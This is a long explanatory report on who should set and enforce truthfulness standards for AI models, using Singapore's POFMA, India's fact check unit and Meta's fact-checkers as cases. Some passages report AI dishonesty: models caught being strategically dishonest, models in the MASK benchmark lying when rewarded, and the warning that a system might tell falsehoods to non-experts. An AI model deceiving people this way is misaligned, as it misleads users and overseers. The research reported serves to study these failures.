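# Who should set truthfulness standards for AI models, and with what safeguards

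## What a truthfulness standard is and what has to be decided

A truthfulness standard is a rule about which false statements a speaker must avoid and how to judge whether a statement is false. Perjury law and newspaper corrections policies are old examples for human speakers. Such rules are much newer for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn patterns from enormous collections of text to produce their own. Millions of people ask them questions, and some of the answers are wrong. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the most capable models now produce fewer "hallucinations" (invented claims stated confidently), but researchers have also caught recent models being strategically dishonest.

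Before engineers can make a model meet a truthfulness standard, someone has to decide what counts as false. The decision could fall to a minister, a judge, a panel of fact-checkers, a crowd of volunteers or the company that built the model.

### Truthful, honest, accurate, neutral

People often treat these four words as near-synonyms, and a rule built on one of them can miss a failure of another.

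A truthful model rarely makes false statements, whereas an honest model states what it internally represents as true, even if that is mistaken. For example, the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, has closed its helpline. A model trained on text from before the closure may still recommend the line, which would be honest but false. If a business selling counselling instructed the same model to say the line had closed, the answer would be true but dishonest, because the model still represents the line as open.

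Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define truthfulness and honesty precisely in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Let Y be the fact that a question asks about. An answer y is truthful if and only if Y = y, and honest if and only if y is the most probable value under the model's own picture of the world, given what the model has observed. A model can therefore always be honest, but it may not always be able to be truthful, because it does not know everything. They also prove that, in suitable environments, a capable enough model with enough information is truthful whenever it is honest.

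Accuracy has to be measured against something. The international technical definition, which the privacy professionals' association IAPP quotes in a commentary on AI and truth, is closeness "to the true values or the values accepted as being true". Somebody therefore has to decide which values to accept as true. A model can score 99% on a test and still give wrong answers wherever the answer key is wrong.

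Some researchers use "accuracy" more narrowly, for the match between a model's belief and the facts. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, used it this way to measure accuracy separately from honesty. They asked models about a fact several times in neutral terms and took a consistent reply as the model's belief. They then put the model in a situation that rewarded a different statement, such as drafting material for an organisation with something to hide, and counted a lie whenever the statement contradicted the belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The models are old by now and the figures will have changed, but it remains true that a better-informed model need not be more honest.

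In that test, Ren and colleagues left out every question whose answer is subjective or widely debated. That is sensible in a benchmark, but a government or platform setting a public standard could not do the same. They also inferred models' beliefs from their behaviour, because nobody can yet reliably read those beliefs directly. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) describes an attempt to do so, using a probe that compares a model's internal signals of truth with the explanation it gives. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, the method scored between 0.55 and 0.74, which is a weak basis for a penalty. Judging whether a model is honest requires knowledge of its internal state that judges do not have, while judging whether it is truthful requires someone to decide what the facts are.

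Neutrality means not favouring one side of a dispute, which is different from being correct. A model that gives equal space to the claim that the Earth is flat is neutral but misleading. In other disputes, the difficulty is the wording. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found Russian state outlets writing that Crimea "rejoined Russia" and Ukrainian ones that Russia "annexed" it. A model can attribute each verb to its side, but if it describes the event in its own words, it has to choose one. A truthfulness standard that covers the topic then has to settle whether the other description is false.

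### Four jobs that different bodies can hold

Setting a truthfulness standard involves four jobs: writing the rule, judging particular statements or systems against it, enforcing the verdict, and hearing appeals.

Whoever writes the rule has to decide what it covers (everything, or only health claims, for example), which reference settles what is true, what date that reference should have, and how certain a judge must be before calling something false. A rule for models also has to tolerate some error because, as Friedl and colleagues point out, no system knows everything.

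Judging takes two forms. In adjudication, a body decides after a complaint whether a statement or system broke the standard. In certification, a body tests a system before release and decides whether it meets the standard. Enforcement ranges from a correction printed beside the statement to a fine, a refused licence or an order to change the model. In an appeal, someone else reviews the decision.

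Suppose a parliament bans chatbots from giving false drug doses. Pharmacists could maintain the reference list and judge disputed answers, a consumer agency could impose fines, and a court could hear the company's appeal. Alternatively, the company could write its own dosing policy, test its own model, fix the faults and answer the complaints. The rule might be worded identically in both arrangements, but only in the first can an outsider contradict whoever judges the answers.

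### Three tests for any arrangement

Capture is control of a standard or its judges by a party with an interest in the verdicts, such as a government, an owner, a funder or a litigant. Assessing the risk of capture means asking who gains from a verdict and whether they can choose, pay, overrule or dismiss the people who reach it. A formally independent body can still be captured. State Media Monitor, the database from which Li and colleagues took their ratings, assesses each state or public media company by its funding, its ownership and governance, and control over its editorial decisions. The same checks would suit a fact-checking panel. The answers can also change over time. In 2025 the database moved the U.S. Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from its independent categories to its controlled ones.

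Legitimacy is the grounds people have for accepting a verdict they disagree with, such as fair procedure, independence and public reasons. Accuracy alone is not enough, because even if a secret panel never made a mistake, the people subject to its rulings would have no way of knowing that.

Error correction covers how someone notices a wrong verdict, reverses it and repairs the damage, and how long this takes. That means asking who would spot the mistake, who could undo it and how soon, and whether the people it misled would find out. A judge who relies on reference works will become outdated as they do. *Truth machines* (Munn, Magee and Arora, 2023) points out that a machine trained only on European texts from before 1500 would place the Earth at the centre of the universe. A certifier relying on the same texts would fail any model that said otherwise.

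The same feature can make an arrangement do well on one test and fail another. A minister who can withdraw a ruling in an afternoon can correct mistakes quickly, but can also withdraw a correct ruling that has become embarrassing.

### How a standard reaches a model's answers

Developers who want a model to meet a truthfulness standard have to build it in, and they can do so in four main places: the training data, the later training that shapes behaviour, the standing instructions, and the sources the model looks up while answering. Other parties can also influence some of these, with or without the developer's knowledge.

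A model first learns about the world from training text that developers have gathered and filtered. Most of that text comes from the web, where what is plentiful depends partly on who publishes freely. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open training collection, for text overlapping with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found 3.1 million matching documents, 1.64% of the total and about 41 times as many as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

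To see whether such text changes answers, Waight and colleagues gave a small open model, Llama 2 13b, additional training on it. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the retrained one denied it and cited the "people's democracy". Training on ordinary Chinese web text also made answers more favourable to the government, though less strongly, so part of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. The experiment cannot show how much state media influenced any commercial model, because companies do not disclose their training data. Waight and colleagues base their conclusion on six studies together and do not call any single one decisive.

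Post-training is the stage after a model has learned from text, when developers shape how it answers. In a common method, people compare several answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Munn and colleagues recount that OpenAI used 40 English-speaking workers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI told them to favour helpful, truthful and harmless answers. In borderline cases, people who do this work rely on their own judgement.

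Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator's errors follow a learnable pattern, every model that performs optimally in training will reproduce the evaluator's verdicts, including the errors, instead of giving its own best guess. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, the model may still learn to imitate the evaluator, and so give wrong answers to harder questions that the evaluator would get wrong. These results are about idealised systems, but they mean that choosing the evaluators is part of choosing the standard.

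A system prompt is the standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user's message. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes a hand-written fix for the closed helpline, which tells the model to send people to a different organisation's line. It also says that Claude can discuss virtually any topic "factually and objectively", but doesn't say who decides whether it has. Outsiders can read only some of these instructions. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, for some chats with web search switched off, and keeps the other versions private.

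Steering is a deliberate change to what a model tends to answer, and developers can do it through post-training or the system prompt. The helpline repair is an example few people would object to. xAI has acknowledged a more awkward case, in which a change to the response software of its chatbot, Grok, steered it towards a particular political topic.

Finally, many chatbots look up documents while they compose an answer. Li and colleagues tested how this affects answers by asking four models 720 questions about 251 disputed territories and giving them either Wikipedia articles or state media to draw on. State media pulled answers towards the claims of the country that had published it. Factuality, measured as agreement with Wikipedia, fell in 8 of 16 set-ups with state media and rose in 2, whereas it rose in 7 of 8 with Wikipedia. This measure favoured Wikipedia, but some bias of this kind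 seems hard to avoid, since any score for the ownership of contested land needs an authority to score against.

A developer cannot avoid these decisions. Training on the web as it comes favours whoever publishes most and blocks crawlers least. Li and colleagues found that between 2013 and 2025 the share of English state-media pages that came from editorially controlled outlets rose from 39% to 93%, with the steep final rise mainly due to independent outlets blocking crawlers. State media of every kind made up well under 1% of the English pages. Skipping post-training is not a practical alternative, because a model without it is a poor tool for most tasks. The FTC (2026), the US consumer-protection agency, and its critics now dispute whether "accuracy" has a neutral baseline at all. The FTC's proposal responds to an order about state laws that alter models' "truthful outputs". Critics such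 as Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) reply that there is no purely factual stage to return to.

### How an answer differs from a post

Most experience of policing falsehood online concerns social media posts. A post has fixed wording, which is the same for every reader, and usually a date and an account attached. A reader who thinks a post is false can link to it, reply to it or send it to a fact-checker.

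A chatbot normally shows its answer to one person. The company may keep a log, but other users cannot see it, and critics have no public record of what the model told people.

The wording also varies from user to user. Claude's users can set personal preferences, switch web search on or off, and let the model draw on earlier chats. Language matters too. Waight and colleagues had nine annotators, who did not know the purpose of the comparison, compare Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China's leaders and institutions. The annotators judged the Chinese version more favourable 75.3% of the time. Answers could also vary with what a user knows. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) warned that a system might tell the truth to experts and falsehoods to the people least able to recognise them.

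Correcting one post leaves all others unchanged, including copies of the same claim from other accounts. By contrast, a company that retrains a model or edits its system prompt can change the answers to a question in future conversations for every user of that version at once, but it can't change the answers users have already received.

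## Singapore and India: governments that declare statements false

Governments are obvious candidates for judging what is false because they have statisticians, inspectors and records that few private bodies can match, and they can enforce their decisions. But many of the claims they would judge are about governments themselves. Singapore's ministers have had the power to declare online statements false since October 2019, and they use it regularly. India's central government gave itself a narrower power in 2023, covering claims about its own work, but the courts blocked it before the responsible unit could start work. Both laws apply to statements that people have already published, unlike China's rules for chatbots, which require tests before release.

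### A Singapore order from start to finish

The Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) allows any minister to order a correction if someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore and the minister considers it in the public interest to act. Both conditions are broad. A statement counts as false if even part of it is misleading, and it counts as communicated if one person in Singapore can read it online. The public interest includes security, public health and the outcome of elections, as well as preventing a loss of public confidence in the government. A minister can issue the order even if the person who receives it did not know the statement was false.

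The Singapore Court of Appeal recounted the history of one early order in *The Online Citizen Pte Ltd v Attorney-General* (2021). In June 2019 the Singapore Democratic Party, an opposition party, published an article calling for limits on hiring foreigners. It mentioned "a rising proportion of Singapore PMETs (professionals, managers, executives and technicians) getting retrenched", or laid off. Later that year the party linked to the article from two Facebook posts. One included a graph in which "local PMET employment" fell while foreign employment rose.

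On 14 December 2019 the Minister for Manpower issued three correction directions, the Act's standard order. They identified as false the statements that layoffs of local PMETs had been increasing and that local PMET employment had gone down. The party had until 4 p.m. the next day to put a notice at the top of the article and of both posts. The notice had to state that the material contained a false statement, give the ministry's account and link to a government page with figures. The party did not have to delete or change anything it had written, and it complied with the directions.

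A recipient who disagrees with an order must first ask the minister who issued it to cancel it. The party did so on 3 January 2020, and the minister refused three days later. The recipient can go to the High Court only after a refusal, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The court can set the order aside only if the recipient did not communicate the statement in Singapore, the statement is true or is not a statement of fact, or compliance is technically impossible. A recipient can contest whether the order serves the public interest only through judicial review, in which a court considers whether a decision was lawful rather than whether it was right.

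The High Court dismissed the party's case on 5 February 2020. On 8 October 2021, almost 22 months after the original order, the Court of Appeal set aside one part of it. The minister had taken "local" in the graph to include permanent residents, as the official statistics do. The judges found that readers of a post about protecting Singaporeans would take the word to mean citizens only, so the party had never made the statement the minister declared false. The government then issued a new correction direction, according to Goh's 2024 analysis for The Straits Times, *Govt to continue studying if levers beyond Pofma are needed*.

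If a recipient does not put up the notice in time, usually within a day, the government can order the platform to attach it or internet providers to block the page. If a site or social media page has carried at least three different falsehoods within six months, the minister can make it a "declared online location", which must display a warning and may not earn money. The counts below come from the POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026) and cover 92 cases.

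| Measure | Who has to act | What they have to do | Number to 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction direction | Whoever communicated the statement | Display a correction notice | 146 |
| Targeted correction direction | The platform | Send the notice to users who saw the statement | 39 |
| General correction direction | Large platforms, newspapers, broadcasters or telecoms companies | Carry the notice to all users or readers | 5 |
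| Access blocking order | Internet providers | Block the page in Singapore | 5 |
| Declared online location | The site or page | Display a warning and stop earning money | 27 |
| Access disabling order | The platform | Cut off a declared page in Singapore | 3 |
| Order to take down a statement or restrict accounts | The author or the platform | Remove the statement or shut out the accounts | 0 |

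Defying an order can also lead to prosecution. The activist Kokila Annamalai responded to a correction direction with an article titled "I Defy". She contested the resulting charge in October 2026 in the first trial of its kind, according to CNA's *Activist Kokila Annamalai contests charge of allegedly defying POFMA order* (2026).

### What the Court of Appeal decided

The judges heard the party's appeal together with one from The Online Citizen (TOC), an alternative news site. In January 2020 TOC had reported an allegation by a Malaysian group, Lawyers for Liberty, that officers at Changi Prison had instructions to kick a prisoner's neck if the rope broke during a hanging. Six days later the Minister for Home Affairs ordered a correction. TOC argued that it had reported the allegation neutrally, and that its report was true because the group had made the allegation. The judges rejected this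 defence because Parliament was concerned with falsehoods reaching readers, whether or not the publisher endorsed them. Attributing a claim to its source, the usual way of reporting on a dispute, therefore gives no protection under the Act.

The judges in the two cases had also disagreed about who bears the burden of proof. In the party's case, Justice Ang Cheng Hock put it on the minister, who wanted to limit someone's speech and usually had far more information. In TOC's case, Justice Belinda Ang put it on the person who made the statement, because the Act lists what an appellant has to establish.

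The Court of Appeal adopted a two-stage process. The recipient must first offer material that raises a reasonable suspicion that the order is wrong. If the recipient does so, the minister must respond with evidence, and the court decides which account is more likely. The judges gave three reasons for making the recipient go first. Courts presume that officials act lawfully until someone offers evidence to the contrary. Without a threshold, anyone could make a minister defend an order against a baseless challenge. The regulations also require the minister to give the basis for calling a statement false, so the recipient has something specific to answer.

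The judges described the first stage as a low bar. That seems fair for a dispute about employment, where there are published figures to argue over, but outsiders have a much harder time producing evidence about an execution chamber. TOC applied to submit affidavits from a Malaysian lawyer who had heard the allegations from a former prison officer, but by the hearing it was no longer trying to prove the allegations. The government's evidence was an affidavit from a prison official. The judges also accepted that a minister may sometimes base an order simply on what the minister and officials know.

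The judges upheld the law but rejected one of the government's arguments on free speech. Singapore's constitution protects citizens' speech but allows parliament to restrict it for reasons such as public order. The Attorney-General argued that a false statement is unprotected even before a court has examined it. The judges called this untenable because it would make a statement false on the minister's word, and "The Minister may, after all, be mistaken". A statement keeps its protection at least until a court finds it false.

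The judges also held that a correction direction does not restrict speech, because the author can leave the original up. TOC cited the American doctrine against compelled speech and objected that the notice forced it to call its own work false. The judges answered that TOC could have announced, just as visibly, that it was contesting the order. Even if such orders did restrict speech, the judges would have allowed them in the interest of public order, which they read as including the protection of elections and trust in the government from falsehoods. They declined to require ministers to choose the least restrictive remedy.

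### How often orders fail, and who receives them

Goh reports that by June 2024 ministers had granted only one of 14 requests to cancel an order. That request concerned East Asia Forum, an Australia-based site that had published an article by a Singapore academic. The minister cancelled the order after the author had publicly apologised and asked every site to remove the article, so the minister does not seem to have been admitting a mistake. Ministers also granted all three requests to vary an order, each time because the recipient could not comply for technical reasons.

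Eight of the 13 recipients whose requests failed went to the High Court. Six lost, one withdrew, and the Singapore Democratic Party won in part.

These numbers could mean that ministers choose clear cases, in which an appeal would be hopeless, or that the narrow grounds for appeal, the cost and the wait put off people who have a reasonable case. The government favours the first explanation. The digital and law ministries point out in their *MDDI-MinLaw Joint Statement on Print Correction Notices under POFMA* (2026) that TOC never disputed 20 of the directions it had received. But a small news site might let an order stand because it agrees with it, or because it cannot afford to fight every one.

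A dismissal also does not always mean the court agreed with the minister. Malay Mail (2022) reported that a High Court judge dismissed another TOC appeal that year because the site was already offline and winning would have made no difference. That case concerned posts accusing police officers of bullying a woman with dementia.

The main argument for giving this power to ministers is speed, and their record on speed is mixed. Goh found that the most common gap between a post and an order was one day, and that ministers rebutted many Covid-19 rumours within a day, but the average gap was 6.25 days. Leaving aside some outliers, the longest was 40 days, for a blog post about vaccines. After a week or more, many people who read a post will not come back to see the notice. The targeted correction direction partly solves this by requiring the platform to send the correction to users who saw the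 original.

Ministers also decide which falsehoods to pursue. The POFMA Office has had an online form for public reports since 2021. By the end of January 2025 it had received 1,276 reports, according to MDDI (2025), the digital ministry, and nine directions concerned falsehoods reported through the form. Many of the other reports may have been about opinions, trivial errors or true statements, but the published figures do not separate these. Still, readers cannot tell whether a statement without a notice has passed a check or was never checked. Eugene Tan, a law professor whom Goh quotes, worries that some people will assume such a statement is probably not false.

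Of the 163 orders that Goh counted up to June 2024, 44 were about Covid-19. Eleven were about two ministers' rental of state-owned bungalows on Ridout Road, and ten were about a claim concerning plans for a population of ten million. Alex Tan Zhi Xiang, who ran critical pages such as the States Times Review, received the most orders, with 27. TOC and its successor Gutzy Asia received 21, and Kenneth Jeyaretnam, the leader of the opposition Reform Party, received 12. Together they received more than a third of the total. Carol Soon, a researcher at Singapore's Institute of Policy Studies, told the newspaper that the government generally acts against prominent political figures and activists. She took this as a sign that it recognises their influence.

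This pattern alone does not prove bias. People who publish a lot about the government will make more false statements about it than people who don't, and the Covid-19 orders had a clear public health purpose. A fair test would need a sample of false statements from all sides, including supporters of the government, and a count of how many led to an order. None of the published figures allows that comparison.

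### Where fact ends and inference begins

The Act covers statements of fact, not opinions. To apply it, a minister has to turn a passage into a definite claim, labelled the "subject statement" in the order. Under the Court of Appeal's test, which disregards the author's intention, judges first establish what the minister meant by the subject statement. They then ask whether an appreciable segment of readers, or a particular class of them, would find that claim in the text. If so, they consider whether it is factual and whether it is false.

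The online magazine Jom lost on this point in the Singapore High Court's *The Inquiry Pte Ltd v Attorney-General and another matter* (2023). It had criticised the Ridout Road rentals and called it shocking that more than S$1 million of public money had gone on renovations. One order attributed to Jom the claim that the state land authority had spent the money "because the Ministers were to be the tenants", although Jom had not stated that reason. A second order concerned Jom's article about an Instagram post that users in Singapore could no longer see. Jom had asked in the headline whether Instagram had given in to a censorship request, and had written that it did not know whether the request came from the minister. The order treated the article as claiming that the government had caused the block.

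Jom added notes denying that it had made any of these claims. In court, it accepted that the claims were false and argued only that its articles had not made them. Gutzy Asia's *High Court dismisses Jom’s appeals against correction directions* (2023) reports that the judge followed the 2021 framework and dismissed both appeals. The judgment came about seven weeks after the order, which is fast for a court.

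A dispute in March 2026 involved more inference. A British outlet, Declassified UK, had reported that Israeli military data included two holders of Singapore passports. K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, told parliament that the ministry had no substantiated information that any Singaporean had served in the Israeli forces, and that Israel had not replied to a request for information. TOC described these answers in an article as "careful, precise, and notably incomplete". On 26 March it received a correction direction, authorised by Shanmugam, that identified six statements as false.

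The Online Citizen (TOC) complied and published a rebuttal, *Analytical Inference Is not a false statement of fact* (2026). By TOC's account, the order attributed three claims to it: that the minister had deliberately given incomplete answers, that the government could identify the two people but had chosen not to, and that the government had held back to protect relations with Israel. TOC replied that it had only drawn inferences from public conduct. For example, it had reasoned that a government would not make a formal request to Israel unless it had something specific to ask about. TOC also quoted Shanmugam's 2019 statement to parliament that the Act would not cover views based on accurate facts.

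The government said it had taken no action against Declassified UK because it could not tell whether the report was true. TOC argued that a government in that position cannot declare claims about its response false. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a government can know why it did not act without knowing whether two Singaporeans served in a foreign army. An article can also leave readers with a definite accusation while stating it only as an inference, and the Court of Appeal's test takes that into account.

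TOC has a stronger argument about who was judging. The disputed claims concerned a minister's motives, and the best evidence of those is the minister's own word. A court could ask for documents only after TOC had produced some material suggesting that the minister's account was wrong.

A truthfulness standard for AI models would have the same problem with paraphrase. Much of what a chatbot writes is summary and inference, so a judge must first decide what an answer claims. A judge who is free to restate the answer could rule a careful sentence false or let a misleading one pass.

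### The arguments over ministers as judges

The government's main defence is that POFMA adds information instead of removing it. Ministry spokespeople told Goh that readers can see the statement and the correction side by side and make up their own minds. The record mostly supports this defence, since ministers have never used the powers to order an author or a platform to take down a particular falsehood. But they have blocked readers in Singapore from whole pages. Facebook called one such order, against the States Times Review in 2020, disproportionate.

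The second defence is that the courts have the last word. The day after the 2021 judgment, the Attorney-General's Chambers objected to press reports that it had argued for ministers to determine truth. It wrote that its position had always been that the court ultimately does so (AGC 2021). On appeal, the High Court decides afresh whether the statement is false, without deferring to the minister. That goes further than the judicial review available under Singapore's older broadcasting law.

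The critics' main objection is that ministers judge claims about themselves and their colleagues. A minister chooses which statement to pursue, decides how to word it, declares it false, writes the notice, and then hears the first request for reconsideration. Outside elections, only a minister can start the process, so a minister's false statement will lead to an order only if a minister wants one. During elections, permanent secretaries, the most senior civil servants, take over, presumably because ministers are then candidates, but ministers also have an interest in how the public sees them between elections.

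Two remedies have come up repeatedly in Singapore. The opposition Workers' Party, whose MPs voted against the law in 2019, wants a court to approve each direction. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist, was among those who called for independent fact-checking platforms. He told Goh that someone with power could one day abuse the system, though he was not necessarily talking about the present, and that it was best to put safeguards in place early.

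Court approval would take time. That could matter a great deal for a rumour about a closed train station during an epidemic, so emergencies might need an exception. In the other cases, an average delay of 6.25 days leaves time for a judge to look at the evidence before the order goes out. At present a court checks an order only after it goes out, and only if the recipient pays for the check, so a wrong order stands if nobody contests it.

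It is unclear whether Singaporeans accept these verdicts. In a survey of about 2,000 people on the 2020 election, which Soon described to the newspaper, 39% were confident that rules like POFMA had reduced false information online, 20% disagreed and 41% took no side. The question was about effectiveness, and people may think a rule works without trusting those who apply it.

The defence that the original stays up would not apply to a chatbot. If a minister ordered an AI company to correct its model and the company retrained it, later users would see only the new answer, without the old one beside it for comparison. The ministries told Goh that POFMA can deal with AI-generated misinformation "under some conditions", but did not elaborate.

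### India's fact check unit

India's rule placed the duty on platforms instead of authors. On 6 April 2023, the central government amended its rules for online intermediaries, the companies that host other people's posts. According to Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union’s appeal on IT Rules 2023*, intermediaries would have to make reasonable efforts not to host information about the "business of the Central Government" that a government fact check unit had identified as "fake, false or misleading". The central government would appoint the unit, which would judge only claims about that government.

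Under the rule, a platform that kept a flagged post online could lose its safe harbour, according to Indian Masterminds. Safe harbour is the protection from liability for users' posts that platforms have under Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act. News reports differ on whether the platform had to remove the post or could just add a disclaimer. Either way, a flag would probably have worked much like an order, because a company hosting millions of posts has little reason to risk a lawsuit over one of them. The post's author has the most reason to defend it, but the platform would have decided whether to contest the flag.

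Kunal Kamra, a comedian known for political satire, challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court, as did the Editors Guild of India and the Association of Indian Magazines. The constitutional issues were whether the unit was arbitrary, which would violate the guarantee of equality, and whether it restricted freedom of speech.

On 31 January 2024 the two judges split. Justice Gautam Patel would have struck the rule down as censorship. Justice Neela Gokhale would have upheld it, finding that it did not have the "chilling effect" on speech that the challengers described, according to Northeast Herald's *Bombay HC strikes down Centre's bid to establish fact-checking unit*. A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful speech for fear of a penalty. Much of the judges' disagreement depends on what one expects platforms to remove. Satirists have little to fear if platforms would remove only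 plain fabrications, but if platforms would remove whatever the unit flagged, its judgment would in practice be final for most posts.

On 20 March 2024, with the case still undecided, the government gave the job to a unit in the Press Information Bureau, its own publicity office. The next day, as Editorji's *Supreme Court puts Centre's Fact Check Unit on hold* reported, the Supreme Court suspended the move because the case concerned freedom of expression. The suspension was to last until the Bombay court ruled. In September 2024 a third judge sided with Patel, finding among other things that "fake, false or misleading" was too vague, and the High Court struck the amendment down.

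On 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court excused the government's 400-day delay in appealing, agreed to hear the appeal and gave the other side four weeks to reply, according to The Free Press Journal's *SC To Examine Centre's Appeal*. The court refused to suspend the High Court's ruling in the meantime. At that hearing the challengers asked who decides whether content is fake. The government replied, "when we see it, we know it is fake", according to The Wire's *Apex Court Urges Balance*, and added that it had no intention of curbing humour, satire or criticism. Even if that is sincere, the reply gives platforms and authors no test to apply before publishing, and gives courts little to check a flag against.

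The March hearing is the last reported step in the appeal, and the rule remains struck down unless the Supreme Court reverses the decision. According to Supreme Court Observer, the government has a separate power to block content through a set legal procedure. It can also still contradict claims about itself. On 10 June 2026, for example, the Press Information Bureau's fact check unit issued a public clarification about social media claims concerning a minister's visit, according to a Delhi High Court order (2026). Platforms can decide for themselves what to do about a post after such a clarification.

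## Facebook's independent fact-checkers

In December 2016, after critics blamed Facebook for spreading invented news stories during the US election, the company began sending suspect posts to outside journalists and limiting the spread of any they rated false. The programme separated jobs that Singapore's ministers combine. Journalists judged the posts, Facebook (now Meta) wrote the rating categories and set the penalties, and a separate network decided which organisations could take part. By January 2025 the programme included 80 media organisations, according to Sarawak Tribune's *How Meta's fact-checking programme works*.

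### From a suspect post to a rating

To join Facebook's programme, an organisation needed certification from the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), part of the Poynter Institute, a nonprofit journalism school. The network's code requires members to be nonpartisan, to publish their sources, funding and methods, and to correct mistakes openly. An outside assessor reviews each application and the network's board decides. Poynter also owns PolitiFact, which the network certifies, so Poynter has an interest in some of the network's decisions. In Europe, Meta also accepts certification from the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, according to Meta's *How fact-checking works*.

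Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) describes how posts reached the checkers. Software looked for signs that a story might be false, such as users reporting it as false or commenting that they did not believe it. Checkers could also find posts themselves. PolitiFact explained that they chose what to check by their own editorial standards. For each rating, they published an article giving the evidence.

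The most serious rating, "false", was for content with no basis in fact, such as a fake quote or a report of a natural disaster that never happened. Milder ratings included "partly false" and "missing context", the latter for material that could mislead without more information. Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* states that the company wrote these definitions but did not change the fact-checkers' ratings.

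According to Facebook's 2018 figure, a "false" rating reduced a post's future views by more than 80% on average. Facebook also labelled the post and linked to the fact-checker's article. It penalised accounts, pages and groups that repeatedly shared such posts.

Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* excludes opinion and anything politicians say. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, argued in 2019 that a private company should not referee political debates. These exclusions kept checkers out of the disputes in which they were most likely to make enemies, but they also meant that an ordinary user could lose most of their audience for a false claim that a senator could make without penalty.

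A publisher that disagreed with a rating could correct its story or dispute the rating. In either case, Facebook told publishers to contact the fact-checker that had issued the rating, and it offered no appeal to anyone else. In Singapore's system, a complaint also goes first to whoever made the original decision, but the complainant can then go to court.

Meta paid its fact-checking partners for articles linked to specific posts, according to Dhaka Tribune's *How Meta's fact-checking program works* (2025). The British charity Full Fact reported receiving $171,800 for the first half of 2019, when it published 96 checks under the programme, or about $1,800 per check. Paying by the article gave Meta no obvious way to buy a particular verdict. But a partner that depended on the money had a reason not to antagonise Meta, which could end the contract.

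### Agreement between checkers

If two competent fact-checkers often reach different verdicts, what happens to a publisher depends on which one checks its story. In *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) collected 22,349 articles from two American organisations, Snopes and PolitiFact, and found 749 claims that both had checked. After adjusting for minor differences between the rating scales, they found only one pair of conflicting verdicts.

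Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with The Washington Post's Fact Checker. The two mostly agreed on plain falsehoods and obvious truths, but agreed much less on statements in the middle of the scale, such as those rated "half true" or "mostly false".

Both studies used only claims that two organisations had independently chosen to check, and such claims are probably clearer than average. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* by giving three professional fact-checkers the same 207 articles, all of which Facebook's software had flagged for checking. The correlation between their accuracy ratings averaged 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and all three chose the same category for only about half of the articles. The verdict on an article that Facebook wanted checked therefore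 often depended on which fact-checker rated it.

### What labels do, and how few posts get one

*Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Each experiment randomly assigned people to see news posts either without labels or with warnings on most of the false ones. The warnings reduced belief in false posts by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among people who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. These are sizeable effects for a short label, although people in an experiment may read labels more attentively than people scrolling through a feed.

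Labels can also mislead people about posts that nobody has checked. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 people a set of headlines. When some false headlines carried warnings, participants rated the unlabelled ones as more accurate than a control group did. Eugene Tan feared this effect in Singapore. In a second experiment, marking some true headlines as verified removed the effect.

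The effect matters because most posts are never checked. The journalist Judd Legum counted 302 checks by Facebook's US partners in January 2020, when the service had around 200 million American users. Software then applied each verdict to copies of the same claim. Facebook said that in April 2020 it had put warnings on about 50 million posts about Covid-19, based on some 7,500 articles. But the matching missed many copies. The campaign group Avaaz reported in August 2020 that only 16% of the already debunked health misinformation it examined carried a warning on Facebook.

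### The BMJ's "missing context" label

On 2 November 2021 the BMJ, a British medical journal, published an investigation into Ventavia, a contractor that had run three of the 153 sites in Pfizer's main Covid-19 vaccine trial. A former regional director, Brook Jackson, alleged that the company had falsified data, employed poorly trained vaccinators and been slow to follow up side effects. Jackson had complained to the US drug regulator in September 2020, and Ventavia fired her the same day.

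From 10 November, readers told the journal that they were having trouble sharing the article on Facebook. Some saw a "missing context" label and a notice that independent fact-checkers thought the information could mislead people. Facebook warned others that people who repeatedly shared false information might have their posts shown to fewer users.

The rating came from Lead Stories, an American partner in the programme. Its article, headlined as a check on whether the BMJ had revealed "disqualifying" flaws in the trial, concluded that the journal had not. Lead Stories refused the BMJ's request to change the article. The journal also asked Facebook to remove the label, without success.

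On 17 December the BMJ's editors, Fiona Godlee and Kamran Abbasi, published an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They called the check "inaccurate, incompetent and irresponsible" and complained that it identified no factual errors in the investigation. The check also described the BMJ as a "news blog" and had "hoax-alert" in its web address.

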